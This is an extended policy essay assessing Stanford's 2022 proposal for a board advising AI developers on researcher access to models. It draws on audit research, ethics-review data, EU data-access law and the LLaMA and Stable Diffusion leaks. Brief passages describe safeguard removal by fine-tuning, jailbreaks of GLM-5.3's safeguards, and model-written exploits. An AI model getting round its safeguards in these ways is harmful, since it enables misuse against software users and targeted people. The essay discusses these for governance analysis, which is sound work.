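In 2021, Bommasani and Liang denied that the path of these models was inevitable. They wanted developers to respect the people whose data they used, "as opposed to indiscriminate scraping". Four weeks after the board proposal, Potts also asked Liang about this. A standard form for documenting datasets includes a question about whether the people in them consented, and Potts said the answer for large language models would have to be no. Liang agreed, saying there was no way even to contact the author of every web page. He suggested training partly on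 artificial data, or building smaller models that look up facts in collections whose owners have given permission, but he did not expect the field to avoid the problem entirely.

People whose writing or personal details are in the training data have a clear interest in who gets to search it. The proposal called for members from different institutions and demographic groups, but did not mention these people. In the invented memorisation study, the only reviewer who would have spoken for them was the civil liberties lawyer, whom the chairs happened to choose.

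Gebru rejects general-purpose models altogether. In a talk reported by Stanford HAI, she said she was "totally against" the push for generality and wanted AI work to proceed "context by context, community by community". Liang and colleagues also wanted decisions to depend on context, but by that they meant the circumstances of each research request, while Gebru meant the place where people would live with the system. Even excellent board members could not have settled that disagreement, because the board's purpose would have been to give researchers access to the kind of model she opposes.

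### Scrutiny without the company's consent

Bender and Gebru object to what the board would have reviewed. Raji's work raises a different problem, that the company under study can refuse. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, August 2022) is about audits, which check an AI system against stated expectations, rather than research access in general. Three of its four authors worked at Stanford, and one of them, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, had given feedback on the board proposal.

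Raji and colleagues compared 13 kinds of audit and inspection, from children's products to nursing homes, and found that the auditor had some way to get confidential information in every one. Outsiders who examined AI systems often had no such access, which Raji and colleagues called the greatest weakness in AI auditing. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues also wanted professional standards to limit auditors' legal liability. A 2024 proposal for a safe harbour took up the problem of liability for researchers who test AI models.

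Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund, rather than the audited firm, paid them. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore suggested that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also proposed an oversight board for AI audits, modelled on the body the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

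By these standards the Stanford board would have partly improved on company programmes, since its chairs would have chosen most of the reviewers. But the developer would still have decided who got access, even if the board had no company members. Anderljung and colleagues, who draw on Raji's work, conclude that whoever controls access can in effect veto any scrutiny.

The Stanford plan's application process would also have given the developer advance notice, because the developer's own reviewer would have read the research proposal before the study started. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods, and another in which unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care. A company that learned in March that a team would test for leaked phone numbers in May could have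 added a filter to the model in April. The filter might be good for the public, but the team would no longer be testing the model as the company had been selling it.

This would have been especially awkward for journalists, who rarely show a company their plans before investigating it. Raji and colleagues wanted access for journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, because academics may favour new questions over those that matter to the people affected.

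The two plans are closer on the technical side. Raji and colleagues wanted to restrict a company's freedom to refuse auditors access, but they did not insist that auditors receive a copy of the system. In the US government's tests of face recognition, companies protect their models by running them through a special API, and the government still gets its results. Hosted access under the Stanford plan could have worked similarly.

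Obliging developers to accept outside auditors requires either a law or an advance commitment by the companies themselves, and Raji and colleagues deliberately left open which. The Stanford board needed only one willing developer to begin. Forcing a company to accept an accredited auditor with a defined task is also easier to justify than forcing it to accept every researcher with an interesting question. Open-ended research would probably still need case-by-case review, but the developer need not make the final decision.

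### Solaiman's more sympathetic view

Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, gave feedback on the Stanford proposal. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), published in February 2023, nine months after the proposal, she credited the proposal and an earlier Partnership on AI project with having "made space for discussion" of the many ways to release a system. She also observed that the field still had no standards body or "default convener" for such discussions.

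She praised Stanford for starting a conversation but did not assess the board's design. Still, her remark about conveners is a fair defence of Stanford against the complaint that nobody had appointed it. No other institution had been appointed either, and if they had all waited for a mandate, developers would have gone on deciding alone. Because there was no appointed convener, companies and critics could also ignore Stanford's invitation without consequence.

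Solaiman shared some of the critics' concerns. She thought that limiting access to selected people could prevent some misuse, but that the organisation choosing them would still be making critical decisions that concentrate power. She also wrote that the people most affected by AI must be able to shape it or avoid it entirely. The Stanford proposal could have given a few of them a voice on the board, but it had no procedure for opting out of a model.

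CRFM chose a different membership when it set up an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on their openness. According to Stanford HAI, the chair is Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, and the other four members, including Ho, are professors at Princeton, Stanford, Harvard and MIT. The board has no members from AI developers, so it is more independent of them than the 2022 plan required, but it hardly represents the wider community. Leaving developers out was also easier here, because the index does not need them to hand over a model.

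People on both sides of the 2021 and 2022 disagreements later worked together. Raji, Ho, Bommasani and Liang all co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for a state policy working group. The group brought together people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so this time Stanford was not the only host.

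## Whether advice alone would have changed developers' decisions

Stanford does not seem to have convened the review board. In their account of CRFM's work in 2022, Wornow and colleagues mention articles in favour of community norms for release, but no board or pilot. The following June, Stanford HAI (2023) recommended that the US government monitor the supply chain of foundation models, evaluate the models publicly and fund research on guardrails for open models. None of these recommendations would have given outsiders a say in who gets a model.

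CRFM turned instead to grading developers. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score was 37. According to Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the index's five advisers meet its staff regularly to discuss how to measure transparency and present the scores. The board proposed in 2022 would have advised the companies themselves. Stanford can publish a low score without the company's approval, but the score does not give researchers access to the company's models.

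The board has no record, so the main prediction behind it remains untested. Liang and colleagues expected that discussion among reviewers would bring out new information and "flip" a developer's initial decision in some cases. One reversal in a thousand would satisfy that prediction, so it is more useful to ask how often advisers change a decision and what makes people listen to them. They named two existing bodies as models for the board, and both have published results.

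### Grant money that waited for the review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asked the researchers behind 16 of its first 41 proposals to respond to its concerns. The 16 were all six proposals for large grants and ten of the 35 for small ones. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel eventually supported all 41.

Some projects changed in substance. The panel asked a team that wanted to build AI tutors whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing the system on diverse groups of students. A team working on workplace stress sensors conceded less. The panel wanted specific protections against oppressive employers, but the team first replied with a plan for protecting its own data. It then promised to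 explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper, which the panel accepted.

Among researchers who had to respond to the panel, 67% said the review had influenced their project's design, compared with 58% of everyone surveyed. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they do not know what these researchers would have done anyway, and that a few had applied for the grants partly because of the ethics review. Researchers on 12 of the 35 small grants did not answer the survey.

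The panel had influence over researchers because they could not get their money until it had finished its review. But the funding programme is the closer counterpart of an AI developer, because it made the final decision. The programme chose the projects it wanted before the panel saw them, and the panel eventually supported all of them. The panel improved some of the projects but changed none of the programme's funding choices, because it never had to argue against one.

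The foundation models board would probably have had similar influence over researchers, who would have revised their plans or accepted a weaker form of access to get a model, but the developer would not have needed anything from the board.

### Conference reviewers and the threat of rejection

At NeurIPS 2021, ethics reviewers also gave advice but did not decide which papers to accept. In eight serious cases, the chairs accepted the paper only on condition that its authors fix the problem, and all eight eventually got in. The chairs rejected a ninth because its authors could not have made the changes in time. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* describes almost the same result at a computational linguistics conference, where six conditionally accepted papers got in and one was rejected. Its chairs concluded that most ethics review should happen before authors submit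 a paper.

In these cases the advice had force because the chairs agreed with it and could refuse to publish the papers. Most ethics reviews carried no such threat, and authors replied to only 140 of the 452 reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted. Some authors who didn't reply may still have improved their papers.

The following year's conference came closer to the Stanford design. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs recommended that four papers be rejected or accepted only on conditions. They explained their reasons in writing and left the final decision to the track's chairs. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) does not report what those chairs decided.

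Ethical advice at the 2021 conference also depended heavily on who gave it. The organisers sent 882 papers to two committees. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the reviewers were noticing something real, though not reliably. Even when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it raised an ethical issue.

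The Stanford board would have avoided the first problem by reviewing every proposal, but it would still have had the second. A developer that wanted to ignore its advice could have argued, with some justification, that three other reviewers might have recommended the opposite.

### When the reviewers lose their hold

Authors who want a paper accepted have a reason to agree with its reviewers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what authors do once that reason is gone. They used ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes reviews even for rejected papers, and found 1,857 papers that were rejected or withdrawn after reviewers flagged them on ethical grounds. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared it with the version submitted to ICLR.

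In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changed methods or procedures, such as a new safety test or the removal of people's names from the data. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

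The 17% figure measures the influence of advice only roughly. Some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons, and the study could not count people who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken, since usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, and authors who ignored a mistaken flag did nothing wrong.

Still, the pattern suggests a risk in the Stanford plan. A team that promised to delete personal details in exchange for a model's weights would have had less reason to keep that promise once it had the weights. The board's influence over developers would have been just as brief. A company could have followed the board's advice and publicly approved a study, then closed the team's account three months later without going against any recommendation.

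### OpenAI's advisers on gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Nobody can add safeguards to a model after its weights are released, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a criminal could make the larger one. Its method was to fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests and train it further on biology and hacking. Before using this method on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried it on an existing model, o4-mini, and asked outside reviewers to criticise it, namely METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

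The advisers read a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11 of the advisers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data about mistakes in laboratory procedures and wrote a new test on the subject using material that was not already online.

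OpenAI also published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations. One recommendation was to stop using a test called ProtocolQA to decide whether the model was too dangerous, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because dropping it would have left a gap. This reasonable answer shows why a developer should not adopt everything its advisers suggest.

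OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR (2025) counted eight in full and a ninth in part. In the ninth, METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model's capability "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety rules treat a model as a serious danger. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were.

The two accounts also differ on how many recommendations were urgent. METR marked six of its 17 as urgent. If the other advisers made the remaining five, there could have been at most 11 urgent recommendations, not 12. The two organisations probably divided or labelled them differently. The discrepancy is small, but it means outsiders can't work out exactly how much urgent advice OpenAI took.

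Nobody could have forced OpenAI to take the advice. The company listened partly because it had asked for the advice and had limited it to changes it could make within 14 working days. The recommendations also went to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI knew that METR would publish its own account. However, METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit that account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

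OpenAI's response is the best evidence that a leading developer will act on outside advice voluntarily, but the advice was about how to test the model. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The Stanford board would have told a developer whether to let a particular person study its model, and following that advice could have meant helping a critic. OpenAI adopted half of the technical suggestions, which it had requested and could carry out in three weeks. The board's advice would probably have been adopted less often, because it would have lacked those advantages.

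### A regulator that can overrule the company

Social media researchers have already lost data access that depended on companies' goodwill. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Advisers could have objected to both decisions, but the companies would still have owned the data.

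The European Union has since taken that choice away from the largest platforms and search engines, which are those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, they must give approved researchers access to internal data for studies of risks to European society. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* and the Irish regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), describe a procedure with some resemblance to Stanford's:

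1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator.
2. The regulator checks the researcher's qualifications and the request.
3. If it approves them, it sends the request to the platform.
4. The platform can ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to allow them.

The company therefore acts third in the process instead of first and last. It also has less control over what researchers study. Platforms publish catalogues of their data, but under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these catalogues should not limit what researchers request. Under Stanford's proposal, applicants would have had to choose from the models in the developer's call.

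Access under the law has been slow so far. Applications opened on 28 October 2025. Citing a Commission official, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had made almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and nobody had received any data. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help advance the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By comparison, Meta voluntarily gave 668 entities access to OPT-175B within twelve weeks in 2022.

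The regulators' own checks account for some of the delay. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The team's account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), says the application failed on five of seven points, including proof that the applicants qualified as researchers and were independent of commercial interests. Two of the applicants had earlier discussed how the procedure should work as part of a pilot. A Stanford board of volunteers might have asked the team to clarify a paragraph and received the revision the same week.

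Forcing a reluctant company to comply also takes time. The Act dates from 2022. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). But X had to produce a plan, which no advisory board could have required.

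The same law will soon apply to an AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service covered by these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers may then be able to get data about ChatGPT that OpenAI would not have offered them.

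Researchers will not necessarily get the access that the Stanford proposal described. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds it odd that ChatGPT counts as a search engine and notes that the Act has no category for large AI platforms. Article 40 concerns a service's data and its risks to the EU, so it suits a team that wants to know how many people receive bad medical advice from ChatGPT, but it may not cover a team that wants the model's weights in order to invent a new fine-tuning method. The designation also does not cover a model that OpenAI has kept out of ChatGPT.

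A good argument from three reviewers might therefore be enough to persuade a company that is merely unsure about an applicant, but only a law like Article 40 will make a company give access to critics it is determined to keep out, and even that will work slowly.

### Promises to researchers, and models few people can use

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a third approach in 2024. Under their safe harbour, companies would promise not to retaliate against researchers who test their models in good faith, either by suing them or by closing their accounts. Studies would not need individual approval. A company would also find it harder to break a public promise to all researchers than to decline advice about one of them.

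A safe harbour helps people who can already use a model, such as anyone with a ChatGPT account. It does not provide access to models that a company is holding back, where a review board would have been most useful. Developers have mostly decided for themselves who gets early access. OpenAI, for example, says it coordinated the outside testing of GPT-5 and gave testers early versions. Anthropic's Mythos programme for life scientists, which the US government is helping to develop, may be an exception, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government's advice has ever changed a decision.

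### A log that would settle the question

Under the Stanford plan, the public would have seen when a developer departed from the board's advice, but not what the developer had intended to do before receiving it. Nobody could therefore have counted how often the advice changed a developer's decision, as Liang and colleagues predicted it would.

A public log could fill the gap with three entries for each proposal. The developer would record its first view and give it to somebody outside the company before seeing any reviews. The board would then add its advice, and the developer would add its final decision. All three entries would become public together, except for details that had to stay confidential.

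Suppose the log covers 100 proposals, and that the developer never changes its mind when the board agrees with it. The figures are invented.

| Developer's first view | Board's advice | Proposals | Final decisions that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 50 | 50 |
| Reject | Reject | 20 | 20 |
| Reject | Approve | 20 | 4 |
| Approve | Reject | 10 | 8 |

The developer's final decision matches the board's advice in 82 of the 100 cases. A press release might call that 82% compliance. But the two would have agreed on 70 cases if the board had never said a word. The board could have changed the decision only in the 30 cases where they disagreed, and it did so in 12. In symbols, if there are *N* proposals, *D* disagreements and *F* flips, then

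agreement rate = (*N* − *D* + *F*) / *N* = (100 − 30 + 12) / 100 = 82%

flip rate = *F* / *D* = 12 / 30 = 40%

Despite a flip rate of 40%, the board in this example slightly narrowed the access it was set up to broaden, because the developer was more receptive to reasons for refusing. The developer followed the board in eight of the ten cases where the board was more cautious, but in only four of the 20 where the board wanted to give a researcher access. As a result, it approved 56 proposals instead of the 60 it had first meant to approve.

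Some of the 12 reversals might have happened without the board, since people sometimes change their minds when they reconsider a decision. The board could check this by withholding its advice on a random half of the proposals until the developer had reconsidered them alone. If the developer reversed itself in 10% of those disagreements, the advice would account for about 30 of the 40 percentage points. The board would have to exclude dangerous requests from the experiment, because it shouldn't delay warning a developer about a serious risk.

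A developer could game the log by recording harsher first views than it held and then appearing to give way. A subtler problem with the Stanford design is that the developer's own reviewer would have taken part in the discussion, so the other reviewers might have moved towards the company's view before the chairs wrote their recommendation. The log would then show that the board and the company agreed, but not that the company had persuaded the board. To detect this, each reviewer would also have to record a view before the discussion began.

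The log entries would also need to name the form of access. If a developer first refuses to hand over its weights and later lets the team work on the developer's servers, the board may have changed the developer's mind, or the developer may have been willing to offer that all along. The Ethics and Society Review had no reversals under the simple definition, yet it changed the tutoring project considerably, and that change would not have appeared in a log with only "approve" and "reject".

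Finally, the log would have to run for some time. Four flips out of 20 is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A board that started small, as Liang and colleagues wanted, with one developer and a few dozen proposals a year, might have logged only ten or so disagreements in its first year.

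## Whether limiting access to approved researchers would have contained the risks

Even if developers had followed all of the review board's advice, the board could have limited access only to models that their owners still kept private. This would have contained a risk only if approved researchers kept the model to themselves and nobody else had a similar one. Within ten months of the proposal, at least one of these conditions had failed in three well-known cases.

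### GPT-4chan and the condemnation

On 3 June 2022, 17 days after the Stanford post, Yannic Kilcher released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. Kilcher is an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's openly available model, on more than three million threads from a section of the message board 4chan that is notorious for racist and misogynist posts. Other researchers had already published the threads as a dataset.

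Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board without saying that they were bots. In The Gradient (2022), the Stanford doctoral student Andrey Kurenkov reports that the bots made over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Hugging Face restricted access and then removed the model, but several people had put copies elsewhere.

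The Stanford board would have had no application to review, because Kilcher needed nobody's permission to download GPT-J or the threads. Once he had trained his own model, he was a developer deciding how to release it, and he asked Hugging Face for advice. The site had no way to restrict downloads at the time. Kilcher asked researchers to email him for the bots' conversation logs, and Kurenkov, who endorsed the Stanford proposal, thought he should have done the same with the model. Better advice might have changed how Kilcher shared the model, but he could still have run the bots.

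On 21 June, Liang and Reich circulated a public statement condemning what Kilcher had done. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Joelle Pineau at Meta, Miles Brundage at OpenAI and Alex Hanna, research director of the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. Liang and Reich accepted that somebody might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher's posting machine-written hate speech among real people while hiding its source, and wrote that his actions "deserve censure".

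A reviewer who reads a plan beforehand can get it changed. Three reviewers might have told Kilcher to test his model on recorded threads instead of live users. Liang and Reich could only criticise him after the posts were up and copies of the model were circulating. But public criticism can reach people who never apply for access to a model, and it may deter the next person. Their statement was an attempt at the kind of professional penalty that Reich thought AI research lacked. It is a weak penalty for somebody who benefits from attention. Kilcher earned no advertising money from the video, but it had 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote about it, and Kurenkov concluded that Kilcher had either wanted or expected to provoke people.

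Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that bots and foul language were normal on that board, and he asked his critics to name one concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. He had not published the code for the bots, and most websites require a login that would have stopped them. Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had published a model already tuned for hate speech, along with code for running it on a server, which saves a lot of work for a programmer who has never trained a model. The release probably made abuse somewhat easier, but neither could say by how much.

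### Stable Diffusion's short research stage

Two months later Stability AI, a London start-up, released an image generator called Stable Diffusion in two stages. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers who requested access and said the company was working towards a public release "soon". More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on a good home computer.

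ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had received the code the week before, and that the model lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. By then the model had reportedly leaked. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the deepfakes to 17 August. According to ActuIA, Stability AI had included a classifier to block offensive images, but users could switch it off. The company made the whole model available to everyone on 22 August, as Willison (2022) recounts in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

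Stability AI's research stage lasted about two weeks at most. Liang and colleagues had wanted conditions on each stage of release, but Stability AI promised a public release before the researchers with access had time to report anything. If the company had joined the Stanford board, reviewers could have spent those two weeks debating who should have access to a model that was about to become public. The leak also made little difference, since it brought the public release forward by only five days.

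### LLaMA: approved applicants and a leaked copy

Meta's language model LLaMA is a better test, because Meta did not plan to give it to everyone. CyberScoop reports that Meta offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, much as Stanford's proposal had suggested, but without outside reviewers. On 3 March 2023, one week after applications opened, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). One researcher compared the leaked copy with the official one and found they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge where the copy came from, so outsiders could not know whether an approved researcher had posted it. Pineau said only that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

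Better reviewers would not necessarily have prevented this. They could have judged whether each study was worthwhile and each laboratory competent, but a single careless or dishonest recipient is enough. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The table shows the result for 668 recipients, the number Meta had reached with OPT-175B, and for fewer, with two invented values of *q*.

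| Recipients of the weights | Chance of a leak if *q* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if *q* is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 668 | 49% | 99.9% |

Liang and colleagues hoped to involve a wide range of researchers, but giving all of them the weights would have increased the chance of a leak. The board could have reduced each recipient's chance of leaking the weights by asking applicants about their security. With hundreds of recipients, however, even a very low chance for each would have left poor odds of avoiding a leak.

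The LLaMA leak was easier to establish than any damage it caused. The Verge quoted security researcher Jeffrey Ladish telling people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan told The Verge that there did not seem to be any documented cases of the malicious uses people had predicted for language models. They excluded cheating by students and AI spam websites because the people responsible were not trying to cause harm.

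### How much harm a release adds

Kilcher had asked his critics what his model made possible that older ones did not. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned that question into a method in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors include Liang, Pineau, Biderman and Jernite. They wanted people to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The method has six steps, which they applied to sexual images of real people made without their consent:

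1. Identify the threat. Somebody alters a picture of an acquaintance or a celebrity to make it pornographic.
2. Find out how common the harm already is. People had long done this with Photoshop, and an older bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can remove such images, and a nonprofit helps them to do so across several sites.
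4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict one particular person, after which somebody with no special skill can use it. They can also get round its safeguards easily, and there had been several cases with real victims.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added harm. The models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading. Websites can still take down versions made to depict a particular person.
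6. State the assumptions. Future models may have better safeguards, but people will keep misusing the ones they already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here, and later evidence supports them. Researchers have counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, some of them built on Stable Diffusion. These variants have been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. If a board had limited Stable Diffusion to approved researchers, it might have delayed this, but only until another company published a similar model.

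The same paper found a low marginal risk for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had good tools, and defenders could use the new models too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. This finding assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that looks much less safe in 2026.

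The method is useful for a board because it requires reviewers to state what they are comparing. If an applicant wants a model's weights, the reviewers should ask how much risk the weights would add beyond that of API access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because people also get around API safeguards. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers, which were largely why Liang and colleagues had urged caution in 2022.

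Judging models by their marginal risk also has a drawback when many developers release models one after another. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available. But if ten releases each raise harm by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. A board that reviewed one application at a time probably would not notice this, though a body that looked at all the releases could.

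### What a delay of three to seven months is worth

By 2026 people could get a powerful model's weights without waiting for a leak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model on 3 December and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

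Open models are further behind at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

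These figures compare released models. A company's lead may be longer with a model it is still holding back, and outside researchers would most need a board for such models.

Anthropic tried to use such a lead deliberately in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, to trusted defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own account, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they wrote that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, and finding vulnerabilities doesn't fix them. Still, the defenders evidently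 did a lot of useful work in those five months.

Most of that benefit goes to organisations that have both early access and engineers to make repairs. A hospital that installs updates late gains less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until people install it.

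Small software teams may gain nothing from restricted access if they aren't invited to take part. Z.ai used this as an argument against such restrictions, and Baptista and Chen report that it wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws but hardly enough to install the fixes everywhere.

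Delaying wider access by a few months helps much less against pornographic deepfakes than against software vulnerabilities, which a company can use that time to fix with an update. The people depicted in deepfakes have no equivalent fix, so the delay postpones the harm and gives websites and legislators slightly longer to prepare.

Some people doubt that even defenders needed the delay. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become public in April. He expected more attacks sooner, but not a new kind of disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period when the whole industry has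 to change how it handles software. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already agreed with the Western security agencies that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious people any longer.

The gap also limits how much damage a leak from approved researchers can do. Suppose the probability of a leak is *p*, a public copy causes extra harm *h* each month, and everyone will be able to download an equivalent model after *G* months. If any leak happens at the start, the expected extra harm is

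*p* × *h* × *G*

With 668 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak from each, the probability of at least one leak, *p*, is 0.49. The expected extra harm is then about one and a half months' worth for a three-month gap and three and a half months' worth for a seven-month gap. With 20 recipients, it falls to between two and four days' worth. Even a few days' worth might be too much for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, but reviewers could accept far more for one that writes slightly better spam.

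A short gap also creates a problem for researchers. OpenAI considers applications to its access programme four times a year, so a researcher who just misses one round could wait three months for an answer. The team in the hypothetical memorisation case wanted the model for six months after that, and anyone might have been able to download an equally capable model before the team finished. A slow board could have taken so long to decide that restricting access no longer protected anyone.

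### Letting researchers in without giving them a copy

The board's supporters can fairly respond to the LLaMA leak that Meta did not have to send anyone the weights. It could have offered hosted access instead, as the reviewers recommended in the hypothetical memorisation case. A dishonest researcher could have shared a password, but the developer could have cancelled the account, and the researcher would have had no file to post on 4chan. The developer would still have had to protect its own servers from theft, as it must do anyway.

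Hosting also lets the developer keep control of a model's safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers can still support much of the research that would otherwise require the weights by letting outsiders inspect and alter the model on their servers, but few researchers are likely to get that access unless someone argues for it.

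Hosting is less reliable against misuse by the approved researchers themselves. If Kilcher had used a hosted model, its owner could have closed his account, but would have had to notice within hours because his bots wrote 15,000 posts in a single day. A researcher could also save a model's answers and use them to train another model, although this usually requires a large number of answers and the owner might notice the traffic.

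Hosting also cannot contain a model's risks once an equivalent model is public. Refusing to let a researcher work on the developer's version then adds little safety and mainly protects the developer from scrutiny. The board could have put an expiry date on its cautious recommendations, or reopened them whenever somebody published a comparable model.

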